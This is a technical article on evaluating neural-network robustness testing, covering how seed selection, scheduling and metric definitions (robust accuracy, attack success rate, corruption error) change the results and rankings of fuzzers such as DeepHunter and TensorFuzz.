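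Zhi and colleagues tested these strategies on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and SVHN (house numbers), with two network designs for each. They used seven tools, including two versions each of the fuzzers DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, one guided by neuron coverage and one by section coverage. The other three were DLFuzz, which searches for new coverage and a wrong label at the same time; LSCG, which searches for inputs unlike the training data; and a random tester with no coverage guidance. Every tool ran for 5,000 iterations except DLFuzz, which does not let the user set the number. The study took more than 14,000 runs. The results below are averages of five runs on sets of 200 seeds, or 500 for SVHN.

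All the tools altered images at the pixel level, limiting how many pixels could change and by how much. A small margin is a natural predictor of failure under such changes, but it may be a poorer predictor for a generator that adds fog or redraws the object, because a network can be confident about a clear photograph and still fail when fog is added.

### Seeds for coverage and seeds for failures

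The table gives Zhi and colleagues' results for DeepHunter guided by section coverage.

| Initial seeds | Coverage, MNIST | Failures, MNIST | Coverage, Fashion-MNIST | Failures, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.3% | 1,136 | 57.2% | 5,705 |
| Chosen for section coverage | 80.1% | 1,767 | 71.5% | 5,695 |
| Lowest margins | 61.8% | 6,883 | 45.2% | 15,839 |
| Highest margins | 62.3% | 632 | 58.8% | 3,147 |
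| Steepest loss | 62.1% | 6,451 | 48.4% | 12,209 |
| Coverage first, then margin and gradient | 76.2% | 3,748 | 68.0% | 8,906 |

On Fashion-MNIST, choosing seeds for coverage raised coverage by 14 points and left the number of failures unchanged. Choosing seeds with low margins nearly tripled the failures, but coverage was 12 points lower than with random seeds. Coverage increases when the images differ from one another, because a second image that activates the same neurons adds nothing. A failure requires only that an image lie close to a boundary between two labels, so 200 images close to the same boundary work well for finding failures. This is a reason to doubt coverage as a proxy for finding failures, at least when researchers use it to choose seeds.

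The mixed set in the last row is a reasonable compromise. On MNIST, 154 of its 200 seeds came from the coverage set, and the other 46 were probably the main reason the mixed set produced more than three times as many failures as random seeds did.

Low-margin seeds produced the most failures in most combinations of tool and dataset, but TensorFuzz guided by neuron coverage found more failures on CIFAR-10 from the highest margins (21,735) than from the lowest (17,710). For DLFuzz on CIFAR-10, low-margin seeds produced 929 failures and random seeds 909, a difference well within chance. Choosing unusual images mostly helped on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not on the harder SVHN and CIFAR-10, so a rule that works on digits may not help on photographs.

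### Why robustness is the hardest goal

To test the third goal, Zhi and colleagues retrained each network on some of the failures and measured its accuracy on adversarial examples made with two standard attacks. Random seeds gave an average accuracy of 14.92% across the four datasets. The strategies' averages ranged from 14.62% to 16.08%, and the gradient strategy, designed for this goal, reached only 14.71%. No strategy was best on every dataset.

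The networks did better on failures held back from retraining, with average accuracies between 46.59% and 52.86%. But these failures came from the same tools and seed sets as the retraining data, so many were probably near copies of images used in retraining. Accuracy on adversarial examples is therefore the better guide. Seeds with low margins ranked first on adversarial examples and last on the held-back failures, so the ranking depends heavily on the test data.

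It is hard to select seeds that improve robustness, partly because several steps separate the choice of a seed from the final measurement. The tool mutates the seed, and the researcher picks some of the resulting failures and retrains the network on them. Zhi and colleagues also fixed the number of failures used for retraining at between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set, so a seed set that yields three times as many failures gives the researcher more to choose from but does not increase the number used for retraining.

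In ordinary software, fixing a bug improves the program, so any test that exposes a bug is useful, but retraining a neural network on a failed test may improve it little. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) compared two generators over the same running times on four datasets. ADAPT, which is designed to increase coverage, found 10,457 failures on average, and the paper's own generator, FOL-Fuzz, found 7,897. Retraining on ADAPT's failures improved robustness by only 24.79%, compared with 39.67% for FOL-Fuzz. Wang and colleagues observed that ADAPT tends to produce many tests around a single seed.

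FOL-Fuzz favours tests by a measure of how close the search has come to the worst perturbation near a seed. For a seed x₀, a mutant x, a limit ε on the change to each pixel, and the gradient g of the loss at x, the measure is

c(x) = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x − x₀, g⟩

The first term estimates how much the loss can rise from the centre to the edge of the permitted region, and the second estimates how much of that rise the mutant has achieved. With one pixel, a limit of 0.1 and a gradient of 5, a mutant that has moved 0.02 scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and one that has moved the full 0.1 scores zero. FOL-Fuzz searches for both very low and high scores because Wang and colleagues wanted to retrain on a mixture of strong and weak adversarial examples.

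This measure needs a mutant, so it cannot rank seeds before a run. Zhi and colleagues used it to pick failures for retraining, but had to pick seeds by the steepness of the loss. A steep slope at the seed means that a failure is probably near, but learning from that failure may not help with other images. Wang and colleagues warn that high losses are easiest to produce around seeds that "do not generalize well".

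However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of the measure. They gave ADAPT ten seconds per seed on three of the datasets, so if it handled seeds one at a time, it could finish only 30 in a five-minute run. Some of its disadvantage may therefore come from reaching few seeds, which a different time setting could have changed.

### Other networks and larger seed sets

Calculating margins for a whole pool takes time, so reusing a seed set on other networks would be convenient. Zhi and colleagues tried this with DeepHunter guided by neuron coverage. On the original MNIST network, low-margin seeds had produced 3.5 times as many failures as random ones. The same seeds produced 3.2 times as many on a network of a different design (8,404 against 2,616), but only 1.3 times as many on a network of the same design with different parameters (5,792 against 4,434). Because the advantage varies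 unpredictably between networks, a seed set chosen with one network is a poor basis for comparing the robustness of two, for the same reason as a pool filtered by one network's errors.

The number of seeds also affects the results. Zhi and colleagues' companion web page, *Time cost of seed selection*, describes runs with 100 to 5,000 random seeds and a fixed 5,000 iterations. Coverage rose up to about 500 seeds and then levelled off. Failures kept rising with the number of seeds when section coverage guided the tools. With neuron coverage they tended to level off, except for TensorFuzz, whose count fluctuated and, on Fashion-MNIST, fell. There, a large initial set already covered most of what the tool could reach, so few mutants were added to the queue, and TensorFuzz favours recent additions when it selects from the queue. The benefit of careful selection generally shrank as the sets grew.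 Failure counts from papers that used different numbers of seeds are therefore not comparable, even if the seeds were all drawn at random.

### Scheduling seeds during a run

*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) started from every test image that the network labelled correctly instead of choosing a small initial set. An image that the network already mislabels is a known failure, so mutating it cannot show that a perturbation caused the error. Xie and colleagues had applied the same filter to a sample. When they compared networks at three stages of training, they used only images that all three labelled correctly, so that no stage started at a disadvantage. The filter can remove many images. The network was 74% accurate on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, which left 7,400 of 10,000 images.

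When the queue holds thousands of seeds, the scheduling rule determines which ones the tool reaches. Vekariya and colleagues compared three rules. TensorFuzz's rule puts the five newest seeds and one random seed from the whole queue into a reservoir, then picks one of the six at random. Only one pick in six can therefore go to an older seed, which is about 2,500 picks over 15,000 iterations, shared among thousands of images.

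DeepHunter's rule lowers the chance of picking a seed as the tool keeps mutating it. For a seed s that the tool has mutated g(s) times, the selection probability is

P(s) = 1 − g(s)/γ, with a minimum of p_min

where γ sets how fast the probability falls. But each mutant that joins the queue is a new seed with a count of its own. A parent image whose mutants often raise coverage may soon have dozens of descendants in the queue, all with high probabilities, while other images wait. Vekariya and colleagues' own rule, Equalized Sampling, counts mutations by parent and skips any parent that has exceeded a limit of 100.

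They combined the three rules with seven coverage criteria on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (German traffic signs), which gave 84 configurations of up to 15,000 iterations each. Their main measure was the share of initial seeds from which the tool produced at least one failure. This share averaged 6.99% with TensorFuzz's rule, 64.61% with DeepHunter's and 77.58% with Equalized Sampling. The advantage of Equalized Sampling over DeepHunter's rule ranged from less than one percentage point on SVHN to 18 points on GTSRB.

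Vekariya and colleagues interpret this share as a measure of how much a tool uses its seeds, and infer that TensorFuzz never selected about 90% of them. The measure does not support that inference. A robust image that survives a hundred mutations counts as unused, just like one the tool never picked, so a more robust network will also lower the share. The iteration budget limits the share too. The SVHN pool had 24,166 seeds, so if each iteration mutates one seed, as the scheduling rules imply, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62% of them. The 48% that both of the better rules achieved is about three-quarters of that maximum.

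The limit of 100 may also not explain the advantage of Equalized Sampling. With that limit alone, a run could spend all its iterations on about 150 parents. Varying the limit between 50 and 250 changed the result by only about one point, so most of the advantage may come from the order in which the tool goes through the queue. Vekariya and colleagues mention no repeated runs, which makes the smaller differences hard to judge, but the gap between TensorFuzz's rule and the other two is too large and consistent for this to matter.

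Generating most tests from a few parents seems to harm retraining. On CIFAR-100, networks retrained on failures from Equalized Sampling gained 84.05 points of accuracy on held-out failures, 60.10 points more than networks retrained on failures from TensorFuzz's rule. On the original test images, the TensorFuzz networks lost 42.77 points, while the Equalized Sampling networks gained 3.42. This fits Wang and colleagues' observation about tests that cluster around one seed.

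However, these gains are probably inflated because the retraining images were mutants of the test images. With Equalized Sampling, nearly every correctly labelled CIFAR-100 test image had a mutant among the failures, and the held-back failures were mutants of the same images. Retraining on such mutants causes the leakage that Ghamizi and colleagues measured, although Vekariya and colleagues treat the original test set as independent because they did not retrain on the unaltered images. The leakage also favours whichever rule spreads its failures over the most test images, so the comparison between rules needs repeating with seeds from the training set.

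### How the choice of seeds can reverse a ranking

In an invented example, the choice of seeds determines which of two tools finds more failures. Each tool makes ten mutants from each of 100 seeds. Tool A makes small, precise changes, which cause 8 failures per borderline seed and none per secure seed. Tool B makes larger, cruder changes, which cause 5 failures per borderline seed and 2 per secure seed.

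| Seeds | Failures found by A | Failures found by B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 borderline, 80 secure | 160 | 260 |
| 40 borderline, 60 secure | 320 | 320 |
| 100 borderline | 800 | 500 |

Each tool behaves the same way in every row, but B finds more failures when there are fewer than 40 borderline seeds, and A finds more when there are over 40. If A's developers start from borderline seeds and compare their 800 failures with the 260 that B found from a random draw, they will report a threefold advantage, even though B would have found more failures than A from the random seeds.

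Zhi and colleagues' results contain real reversals. These are the failures found by DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, both guided by neuron coverage:

| Pool | DeepHunter, random seeds | TensorFuzz, random seeds | DeepHunter, lowest margins | TensorFuzz, lowest margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,424 | 2,960 | 8,455 | 5,780 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7,794 | 11,215 | 19,848 | 15,443 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,325 | 14,777 | 20,387 | 17,710 |
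| SVHN | 4,863 | 3,763 | 19,590 | 13,893 |

On three of the four pools, TensorFuzz outperformed DeepHunter with random seeds, but DeepHunter did better with low-margin seeds. TensorFuzz's results vary a lot from run to run, so chance may have contributed to some of these reversals.

The ranking of test generators can change even between seed sets chosen by the same rule. Zhi and colleagues also tried the rule from an earlier tool, DeepHyperion, which picks digits that differ as much as possible in features such as boldness and rotation. The rule starts from a random digit, so it gives a different set each time. DeepHunter found more failures than TensorFuzz on four of five such sets, but TensorFuzz found more on the other, by 3,897 to 2,782. A researcher who used only that set would have recommended the tool that did worse on the other four.

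### Failure counts and robustness

The number of failures does not measure a network's robustness, though a large number may suggest that the network is fragile. DeepHunter's 8,455 failures on MNIST came from 200 seeds, an average of 42 per seed, but they might be spread over all 200 or come mostly from 20. Zhi and colleagues counted two failing images as different if they differed in any pixel, and they acknowledge that this can inflate the count. Mutants of one seed also tend to fail together, so their failures are not independent evidence.

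Counting seeds with at least one failure would be closer to robust accuracy, but the low-margin set would still misrepresent the pool. Its 200 images are the 2% of the pool with the smallest margins. If all of them failed, robust accuracy would be 0% on these seeds, but this would show only that it is at most 98% on the whole pool of 10,000. Some of these seeds may have been misclassified before any mutation, since the selection rule does not use the correct label and networks make more mistakes on low-margin inputs.

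### Comparing test generators fairly

To compare two generators fairly, a study needs to give them the same seeds, budget, mutation limits and definition of a failure, and the same filter for images that the network already mislabels. For example, a tool that is allowed to change more pixels will usually find more failures.

One seed set is not enough, as the DeepHyperion example shows. Suppose that, on the same five random sets, tool A finds 210, 340, 280, 190 and 400 failures and tool B finds 190, 310, 265, 175 and 370. The counts vary far more between sets than between tools, but A finds more failures on every set, 22 more on average. If each tool had used its own sets, the variation between sets would have hidden this difference. Five sets are still few, because if the tools were equally good, one of them would win all five by chance about one time in 16.

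For their random baseline, Zhi and colleagues followed much of this design, running each tool once on each of five random seed sets. For the low-margin seeds, they ran each tool five times on a single set. Those repeated runs show how much results vary because of a tool's own randomness, but not how much they would vary with other seeds. A thorough comparison runs each tool several times on each of several seed sets.

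An equal budget can mean equal iterations or equal time, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions. In Vekariya and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, 15,000 iterations took 126 minutes with a coverage criterion based on distances from the centre of each class, and 9,354 minutes (about six and a half days) with section coverage. Comparing tools over equal iterations measures how much each gains per step, while comparing them over equal time on the same hardware measures what an engineer can expect from each in the time available. Plotting failures against both iterations and time would show whether the best-performing tool changes.

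The time budget should include the time spent choosing seeds. Calculating margins took 20 seconds on MNIST and soon saved more time than that. In one comparison, the generator took 2,700 seconds to produce 97 failures from random seeds and 115 seconds from low-margin seeds, including the selection. Ranking the SVHN images on coverage, margin and gradient together took 140,000 seconds, or about 39 hours, and few testing campaigns could save that much time through better seeds.

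The stopping rule must also be the same for every tool. If runs end when coverage stops rising, a tool with a coarse coverage measure will be cut off early, as would have happened in Xie and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiment. A fixed budget avoids this, although a tool that empties its queue may stop sooner. In that case, the report should give the tool's actual running time.

Some tools include their own method of choosing seeds, and their developers may object that shared seeds remove part of the tool. In that case, researchers can also compare the complete tools, letting each one choose the same number of seeds from the same pool and counting the selection toward its budget. The comparison on shared seeds is still necessary to tell whether an advantage comes from how a tool mutates images or from the images it started with.

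## Counting inputs that the model already gets wrong

A network will usually mislabel some seeds before anyone perturbs them. A study can count these seeds as failures, leave them out, or count them only if perturbation changes the predicted label. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often require the network to label the original input correctly, but some count any perturbed input whose label differs from the original prediction. For a network with 75% accuracy, this choice can move the result by up to 25 percentage points and reverse a comparison with another network, though it matters little at 99% accuracy.

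### Five possible outcomes

*What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) compares a network's prediction on each clean image with its prediction on the perturbed version, and sorts the pairs into five outcomes. The last column of the table gives invented counts for 1,000 images.

| Outcome | Symbol | Clean prediction | Perturbed prediction | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
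| Harmful flip | h | Right | Wrong | 120 |
| Correction | r | Wrong | Right | 20 |
| Persistent error | s | Wrong | Same wrong label | 60 |
| Changed error | w | Wrong | Different wrong label | 20 |
| Retained correctness | k | Right | Right | 780 |

If the symbols stand for shares of all images, four common metrics follow:

clean accuracy = h + k = 90%

accuracy on perturbed images = r + k = 80%

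accuracy drop = (h + k) − (r + k) = h − r = 10 points

label-change rate = h + r + w = 16%

The drop in accuracy understates the damage because corrected predictions offset newly wrong ones. Here the perturbation made 120 correct predictions wrong and 20 wrong predictions correct, so accuracy fell by the equivalent of only 100 predictions. A less accurate network with 300 newly wrong predictions and 200 corrected ones would show the same drop. Kubis, Skórzewski and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to accuracy differences in *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding*, and add that such differences entirely miss cases where one wrong prediction replaces another.

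A reader who knows only the two accuracies can bound the number of harmful flips. The share of images that are right both times must be at least the sum of the two accuracies minus one, and at most the smaller of the two. In the example, this share is between 70% and 80%, so there were between 100 and 200 harmful flips.

The label-change rate narrows this range. Since the accuracy drop is 10 points, h = 10% + r. Putting this into the label-change rate of 16% gives w = 6% − 2r. A share cannot be negative, so r is at most 3%, and there were between 100 and 130 harmful flips. Wei and colleagues point out that these three metrics leave at most one quantity free. In a task with only two labels, a wrong answer can change only to the right one, so w is zero and the reader can calculate all five shares.

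### Worst-case attacks

The five outcomes describe one perturbed version of each image, such as a blurred copy. In a worst-case evaluation, an image that the network already mislabels counts as a failure from the start, and a later correction cannot save it. Let h now be the share of images that are right at first and that the attack breaks, and k the share that are right at first and survive. Then

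robust accuracy = k

attack success rate = h / (h + k)

and, because h + k is the clean accuracy,

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

With a real attack, the result is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

The identity fails if a researcher attacks every image and measures accuracy on the results. An attack that tries to change the current prediction may turn a wrong label into the right one, and the measured accuracy is then r + k instead of k. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019), in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, avoided this by attacking only the images the network first labelled correctly and dividing by all 500 images in the sample.

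One of Croce and colleagues' MNIST networks labelled 492 of the 500 images correctly. With the perturbation's Euclidean length limited to 1.5, the network still labelled 443 images correctly under a standard gradient attack and 129 under their own attack, so the robust accuracy estimates were 88.6% and 25.8%. They do not list attack success rates in these results, but they include the clean accuracy (the accuracy at a perturbation of zero), from which a reader can calculate them. The standard attack succeeded on 49 of the 492 correctly labelled images, or 10.0%, and the new one on 363, or 73.8%.

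The same quantities give the split of robust error proposed by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images that the network mislabels without any perturbation. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across the boundary between two labels. In the notation above, natural error is 1 − h − k and boundary error is h.

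For the MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues verified exactly, robust error was 49% and boundary error 23%, so the best possible attack would have a success rate of 22.85/73.87, or 31%. Boundary error and attack success rate both count the images that the network classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, but boundary error divides that count by all images and attack success rate by only those classified correctly before the attack. An author could loosely describe any of the three figures as the share of images on which the network fails under attack.

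### Relative corruption error

Researchers who test networks on ordinary image corruption face the same problem with initial errors. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption, including fog and motion blur, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divided each network's error by that of AlexNet, an older network that serves as a yardstick. If E(s) is a network's error at severity s and A(s) is AlexNet's, then for one type of corruption

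corruption error = Σₛ E(s) / Σₛ A(s)

relative corruption error = Σₛ [E(s) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [A(s) − A(clean)]

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the relative version because a network with a low clean error can have a low error on corrupted images even if its accuracy degrades badly. Each bracket in the formula is a drop in accuracy, so here too, predictions that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong.

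The two measures gave different impressions of progress. ResNet-50, a newer network, had an average corruption error of 76.7%, well below AlexNet's 100%. But by the relative measure, networks from AlexNet to ResNet appeared to have become no more robust, and possibly a little less. The table shows how this can happen, using real clean errors and invented errors on corrupted images, averaged over the five severities.

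| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Error on corrupted images | 80% | 61% |
| Increase in error | 36.5 points | 37.1 points |
| Increase as a share of clean accuracy | 64.6% | 48.8% |

ResNet-50's corruption error is 61/80, or 76%, so it looks much better than AlexNet. Its relative corruption error is 37.1/36.5, or 102%, so by that measure it looks slightly worse. But ResNet-50 had more accuracy to lose, because it labels 76.1% of clean images correctly and AlexNet only 56.5%. As a share of clean accuracy, ResNet-50 lost much less. Relative corruption error therefore tends to favor networks with low clean accuracy, and a low value is a good sign only if clean accuracy is also high.

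Hendrycks and Dietterich printed the formula without brackets inside the sum, so a reader could subtract the clean error only once, from the total over all five severities. With the numbers in the table, that would give (305 − 23.9)/(400 − 43.5), or 79%, instead of 102%. Only subtracting it at every severity fits their finding that relative robustness had hardly changed. Anyone comparing relative scores from different papers should check that the code behind them subtracts the clean error this way.

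### How two networks can each look more robust

In this invented example, two networks face the same attack on the same 1,000 images. Network A labels 950 images correctly before the attack and still labels 570 of those correctly under attack. For network B, the counts are 800 and 520. A has the higher robust accuracy, 57% against 52%. But the attack succeeds on 380 of the 950 images that A first labelled correctly, or 40%, and on only 280 of B's 800, or 35%. A therefore ranks higher on robust accuracy, but B ranks higher when the networks are compared by attack success rate.

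Suppose that A also labels correctly all 800 of the images that B gets right. The individual results might then look like this:

| Images | Number | Withstood by A | Withstood by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks right at first | 800 | 540 | 520 |
| Only A right at first | 150 | 30 | 0 |
| Neither right at first | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 570 | 520 |

On the 800 images that both models label correctly, A again does better, with 67.5% surviving the attack against 65% for B. A has the worse overall attack success rate only because of the 150 images that B mislabels even without an attack. These images are hard, and the attack succeeded on 120 of them (80%) against A, which raises A's overall rate from 32.5% to 40%. B's rate excludes these images because it covers only images that B labels correctly before the attack.

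A reader needs the results for each image to tell which network is ahead on the shared images, because the summary figures are consistent with either one leading. A could have withstood the attack on anywhere from none to all of the 150 extra images, so between 420 and 570 of its surviving images are among the shared 800. That is 52.5% to 71.3% of them, a range that includes B's 65%. If A had withstood the attack on 70 of the extra images instead of 30, only 500 of the shared ones would have survived, and B would lead on them by 65% to 62.5%. Whether differences of this size could be due to chance is a separate question that depends on the sample size.

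### Which images to count

Vekariya and colleagues excluded inputs that the model already got wrong. One argument for doing so is that the perturbation did not cause those errors. Excluding them is safe when an engineer compares two attacks on one network, because both attacks are then tested on the same images and have the same denominator. It also saves the time the attack would spend on known failures. Djilani and colleagues make a related argument for comparing networks by attack success rate, saying that robust accuracy reflects a network's initial accuracy as much as its intrinsic robustness.

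When networks are compared, however, this exclusion favours one that misclassifies difficult images. For example, a network might correctly label only the 100 easiest of 1,000 images and withstand every attack on them. Its attack success rate would be 0%, but its robust accuracy would be just 10%. The exclusion can also make an improved network look worse. If a developer trains a network to recognize 50 more images and the attack breaks 45 of them, robust accuracy rises because five more images survive, but the attack success rate will usually rise too.

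Keeping wrong predictions in the denominator suits a study of how often a system gives correct answers under attack. All networks tested on a given set of seeds then have the same denominator, and a network's mistakes don't raise its score. But the resulting measure, robust accuracy, doesn't show why one network scores higher than another. A network with 95% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate has 57% robust accuracy, and one with 70% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate has 56%. These scores are almost identical, although the first network needs to resist attacks better and the second needs to classify more clean images correctly.

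For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend always reporting clean accuracy as well. They add that even a small loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are unlikely and errors under attack cost little. The trade-off is easy to calculate when all errors cost the same. Compare network A, with 95% clean and 57% robust accuracy, with a third network that has 80% and 60%. If an attacker perturbs a share p of the inputs, their expected accuracies are

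95 − 38p and 80 − 20p

The third network is better only when p exceeds 15/18, or 83%. If attacks are rarer than that, its three-point lead in robust accuracy does not make up for its fifteen-point deficit in clean accuracy.

Another option is to use only images that every network labels correctly, as Xie and colleagues did when they compared stages of training. This isolates the effect of the perturbation well. However, the least accurate network has the greatest influence on which images remain, and these will mostly be easy ones. In the example of A and B, the shared set leaves out 30 difficult images on which A was both right and robust. A's 67.5% survival rate on the shared set is a poor guide to its robustness on the whole pool, where it scored 57%.

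The shared set also depends on which other networks are in the study. Suppose a network C is added that labels only 500 of the 800 shared images correctly. If A withstands the attack on 360 of these and B on 370, B now leads by 74% to 72%, although neither network has changed. The lead changes because A withstood the attack on 180 of the 300 removed images and B on only 150. A study that compares twenty networks could end up with a small set of very easy images, so it might be better to compare the networks in pairs.

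The best option depends on the claim. For a claim about performance under attack, the main result should be robust accuracy on all seeds, with clean accuracy beside it. For a claim that one network resists perturbation better than another, results on the shared images are stronger evidence than two attack success rates with different denominators. A table like the one for A and B gives readers both, and it requires no further experiments because the researcher already has the predictions.

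### Unchanged predictions and correct predictions

Some studies need no correct labels because they test only whether a prediction changes. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) presents a test generator designed for unlabelled inputs, which mutates an image slightly and records a failure if the network's label changes. Guo and colleagues reason that two different labels for what looks like the same image cannot both be right. This is sound as long as the image has only one correct label and the mutation has not altered it. But the original prediction may be the wrong one. If the network labels a picture of a wolf "dog" and the mutant "wolf", DLFuzz records a failure and stores the mutant as an adversarial input, even though the mutation corrected the prediction.

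In the first example in this section, this test would record 160 failures, consisting of 120 harmful flips, 20 changed errors and 20 corrections. It would miss all 60 persistent errors. The total is a valid count of inconsistent predictions, but it is a third higher than the number of correct predictions that the perturbation made wrong.

DLFuzz's search method can make corrections more likely. It changes the image to lower the network's confidence in its current label and raise its confidence in the next most likely labels (four by default). When the current label is wrong, the right one will often be among those labels, so the search may change the image in a way that makes the network choose it.

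Guo and colleagues tested DLFuzz on 20 randomly chosen images for each of six networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that these two architectures mislabelled 27.6% and 23.9% of clean ImageNet images. At those rates, each would mislabel about five of the 20 images before any mutation. Guo and colleagues checked all 366 adversarial inputs by hand and found none in which the mutation had changed what the image showed. That supports their assumption about the correct label, but does not show how many of the 366 mutations had corrected a wrong prediction. Researchers with labelled data can avoid this problem by comparing the prediction for every mutant with the correct label.

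Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured changes without using correct labels, but they did so deliberately. Their ImageNet-P benchmark consists of short sequences in which an image gradually shifts, rotates or brightens, for example. For a sequence of n frames x₁ to xₙ,

flip probability = (1/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ 1[f(xⱼ) ≠ f(xⱼ₋₁)], for j from 2 to n

and they average this over all the sequences. It measures how erratic the predictions are, which matters to users who see a label flicker on a screen. It does not measure accuracy. If a network is right on the first of 31 frames, then switches to one wrong label and keeps it, there is only one change in 30 comparisons, a flip probability of 3.3%. For sequences of random noise, where the frames have no natural order, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each frame with the clean image instead, and the same predictions would give 100%.

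Formal verification can have the same problem. Some verifiers prove that the network gives the correct label under every allowed perturbation, while others prove only that its predicted label does not change. The two properties are equivalent for an image that the network labels correctly. If the network mislabels the image, a proof that the prediction cannot change means that the network is also wrong on every allowed perturbation of that image.

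For example, suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 images correctly, and a verifier proves that the predicted label cannot change for 500 of these and for 80 of the 200 mislabelled images. The study could report 58% certified robustness, but only 50% of the images are certified to receive the correct label, so the lower bound on robust accuracy is 50%. If the study reports only the 58% and the clean accuracy of 80%, a reader can be sure of just 38%, because all 200 mislabelled images might be among those certified. A network that gives every input the same label would have 100% certified robustness by this count, whatever its accuracy. Certified robustness above clean accuracy therefore shows that the count includes wrong predictions.

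Zhang and colleagues use such a network in a simple example with two labels. The inputs lie on a line divided into narrow stripes that are alternately negative and positive, and a perturbation can move any input into a neighbouring stripe. One classifier labels every unperturbed input correctly, and the other always answers "positive". Which is more robust depends on the definition of an adversarial example. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish three definitions, which lead to these failure rates in the stripe example:

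| A perturbed input counts as adversarial if its predicted label differs from | Perfect classifier | Always "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| The prediction on the original | 100% | 0% |
| The correct label of the original | 100% | 50% |
| The correct label of the perturbed input | 0% | 100% |

The example is artificial because the perturbations change the correct label, which a sound robustness test should not allow. If the correct label stayed the same, the last two definitions would be equivalent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that all three give nearly the same result for accurate networks and small perturbations. The difference between counting changed predictions and counting wrong ones then comes only from images that the network mislabelled before perturbation, so it cannot exceed the clean error. It is at most 2 percentage points for a network with 98% clean accuracy, but could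 be as much as 26 for the CIFAR-100 network that Vekariya and colleagues tested, which had 74% accuracy.

The distinction also matters in training. Zhang and colleagues count only correctly classified images in boundary error, but TRADES, the training method they based on it, penalizes any difference between the clean and perturbed predictions, regardless of the correct label. On a misclassified image, this penalty encourages the network to keep its wrong answer, although another part of the training objective pushes it towards the right one. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes this as a problem and notes that a later method, MART, treats correctly and incorrectly classified images separately. The paper also gives the opposing argument that robustness is essentially stability around natural inputs and so should not inherently require labels.

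Whether stability is valuable in itself depends on how the prediction is used. Kubis and colleagues studied language models that interpret voice-assistant commands. They turned written commands into synthetic speech, converted the speech back to text with a speech recognizer, and compared the models' outputs before and after. If another program acts on the output, even a change from one wrong answer to another can alter what the assistant does. Kubis and colleagues therefore defined six robustness measures that treat changed errors and corrections differently. The table gives these measures in the symbols used above, counting only commands whose text changed in the conversion. The scores are for one speech synthesizer and two tasks: recognizing the user's intent and filling slots (extracting details such as a date).

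| Formula | Changed errors count as | Corrections count as | Intent score | Slot score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (k + s) / (h + r + s + w + k) | Failures | Failures | 80.2% | 33.9% |
| k / (h + r + k) | Irrelevant | Failures | 81.6% | 39.0% |
| (k + s) / (h + s + w + k) | Failures | Irrelevant | 81.3% | 34.7% |
| k / (h + k) | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | 82.8% | 40.2% |
| (k + s + r) / (h + r + s + w + k) | Failures | Successes | 81.6% | 36.2% |
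| (k + r) / (h + r + k) | Irrelevant | Successes | 83.1% | 42.0% |

The first formula is one minus the label-change rate and suits a system in which other programs rely on consistent output, even when it is wrong. The fourth is one minus the share of right answers lost and is useful for tracking whether a new speech recognizer makes results worse. The choice of measure changes the intent score by about three points and the slot score by about eight. It did not affect the comparison between the study's two speech synthesizers, because the models scored higher with the same one on all three tasks under all six measures. A researcher unsure which measure to use can compare results under several to see whether the conclusion changes.

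### Recovering one metric from another

If a study defines attack success rate over initially correct images and measures everything on the same seeds, any two of clean accuracy, robust accuracy and attack success rate determine the third:

attack success rate = 1 − robust accuracy / clean accuracy

boundary error = clean accuracy − robust accuracy = clean accuracy × attack success rate

Without a stated denominator, this no longer works. Say a paper reports 80% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate. Its robust accuracy could be any of the following:

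| Possible meaning of the 40% | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Share of initially correct images that the attack broke | 48% |
| Share of all images that went from right to wrong | 40% |
| Share of all images whose label changed | 40% to 60% |
| Share of all images that were wrong after the attack, including initial errors | 60% |

The third meaning gives a range because up to 20 percentage points of the label changes could have occurred on images the model already got wrong. Djilani and colleagues use this definition to separate robustness from clean accuracy, but it does so only partly, because an attack also counts as successful when it corrects a wrong label or replaces it with another wrong one. This flaw hardly affects their most striking comparison, in which one attack's success rate fell from 87.39% on an undefended network to 2.17% on a defended one. Even if the defended network labelled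 only half of the clean images correctly, the attack made it mislabel at most 4.3% of those.

When a paper does not define its failure rate, a graph of failures against perturbation size may show which definition it used. At zero perturbation, the rate equals the clean error if it includes initial errors, and is zero if it excludes them or counts label changes, so the graph cannot separate the last two definitions. Some values can also rule out a definition. For instance, if clean accuracy is 80%, a 90% attack success rate cannot be the share of all images that went from right to wrong.

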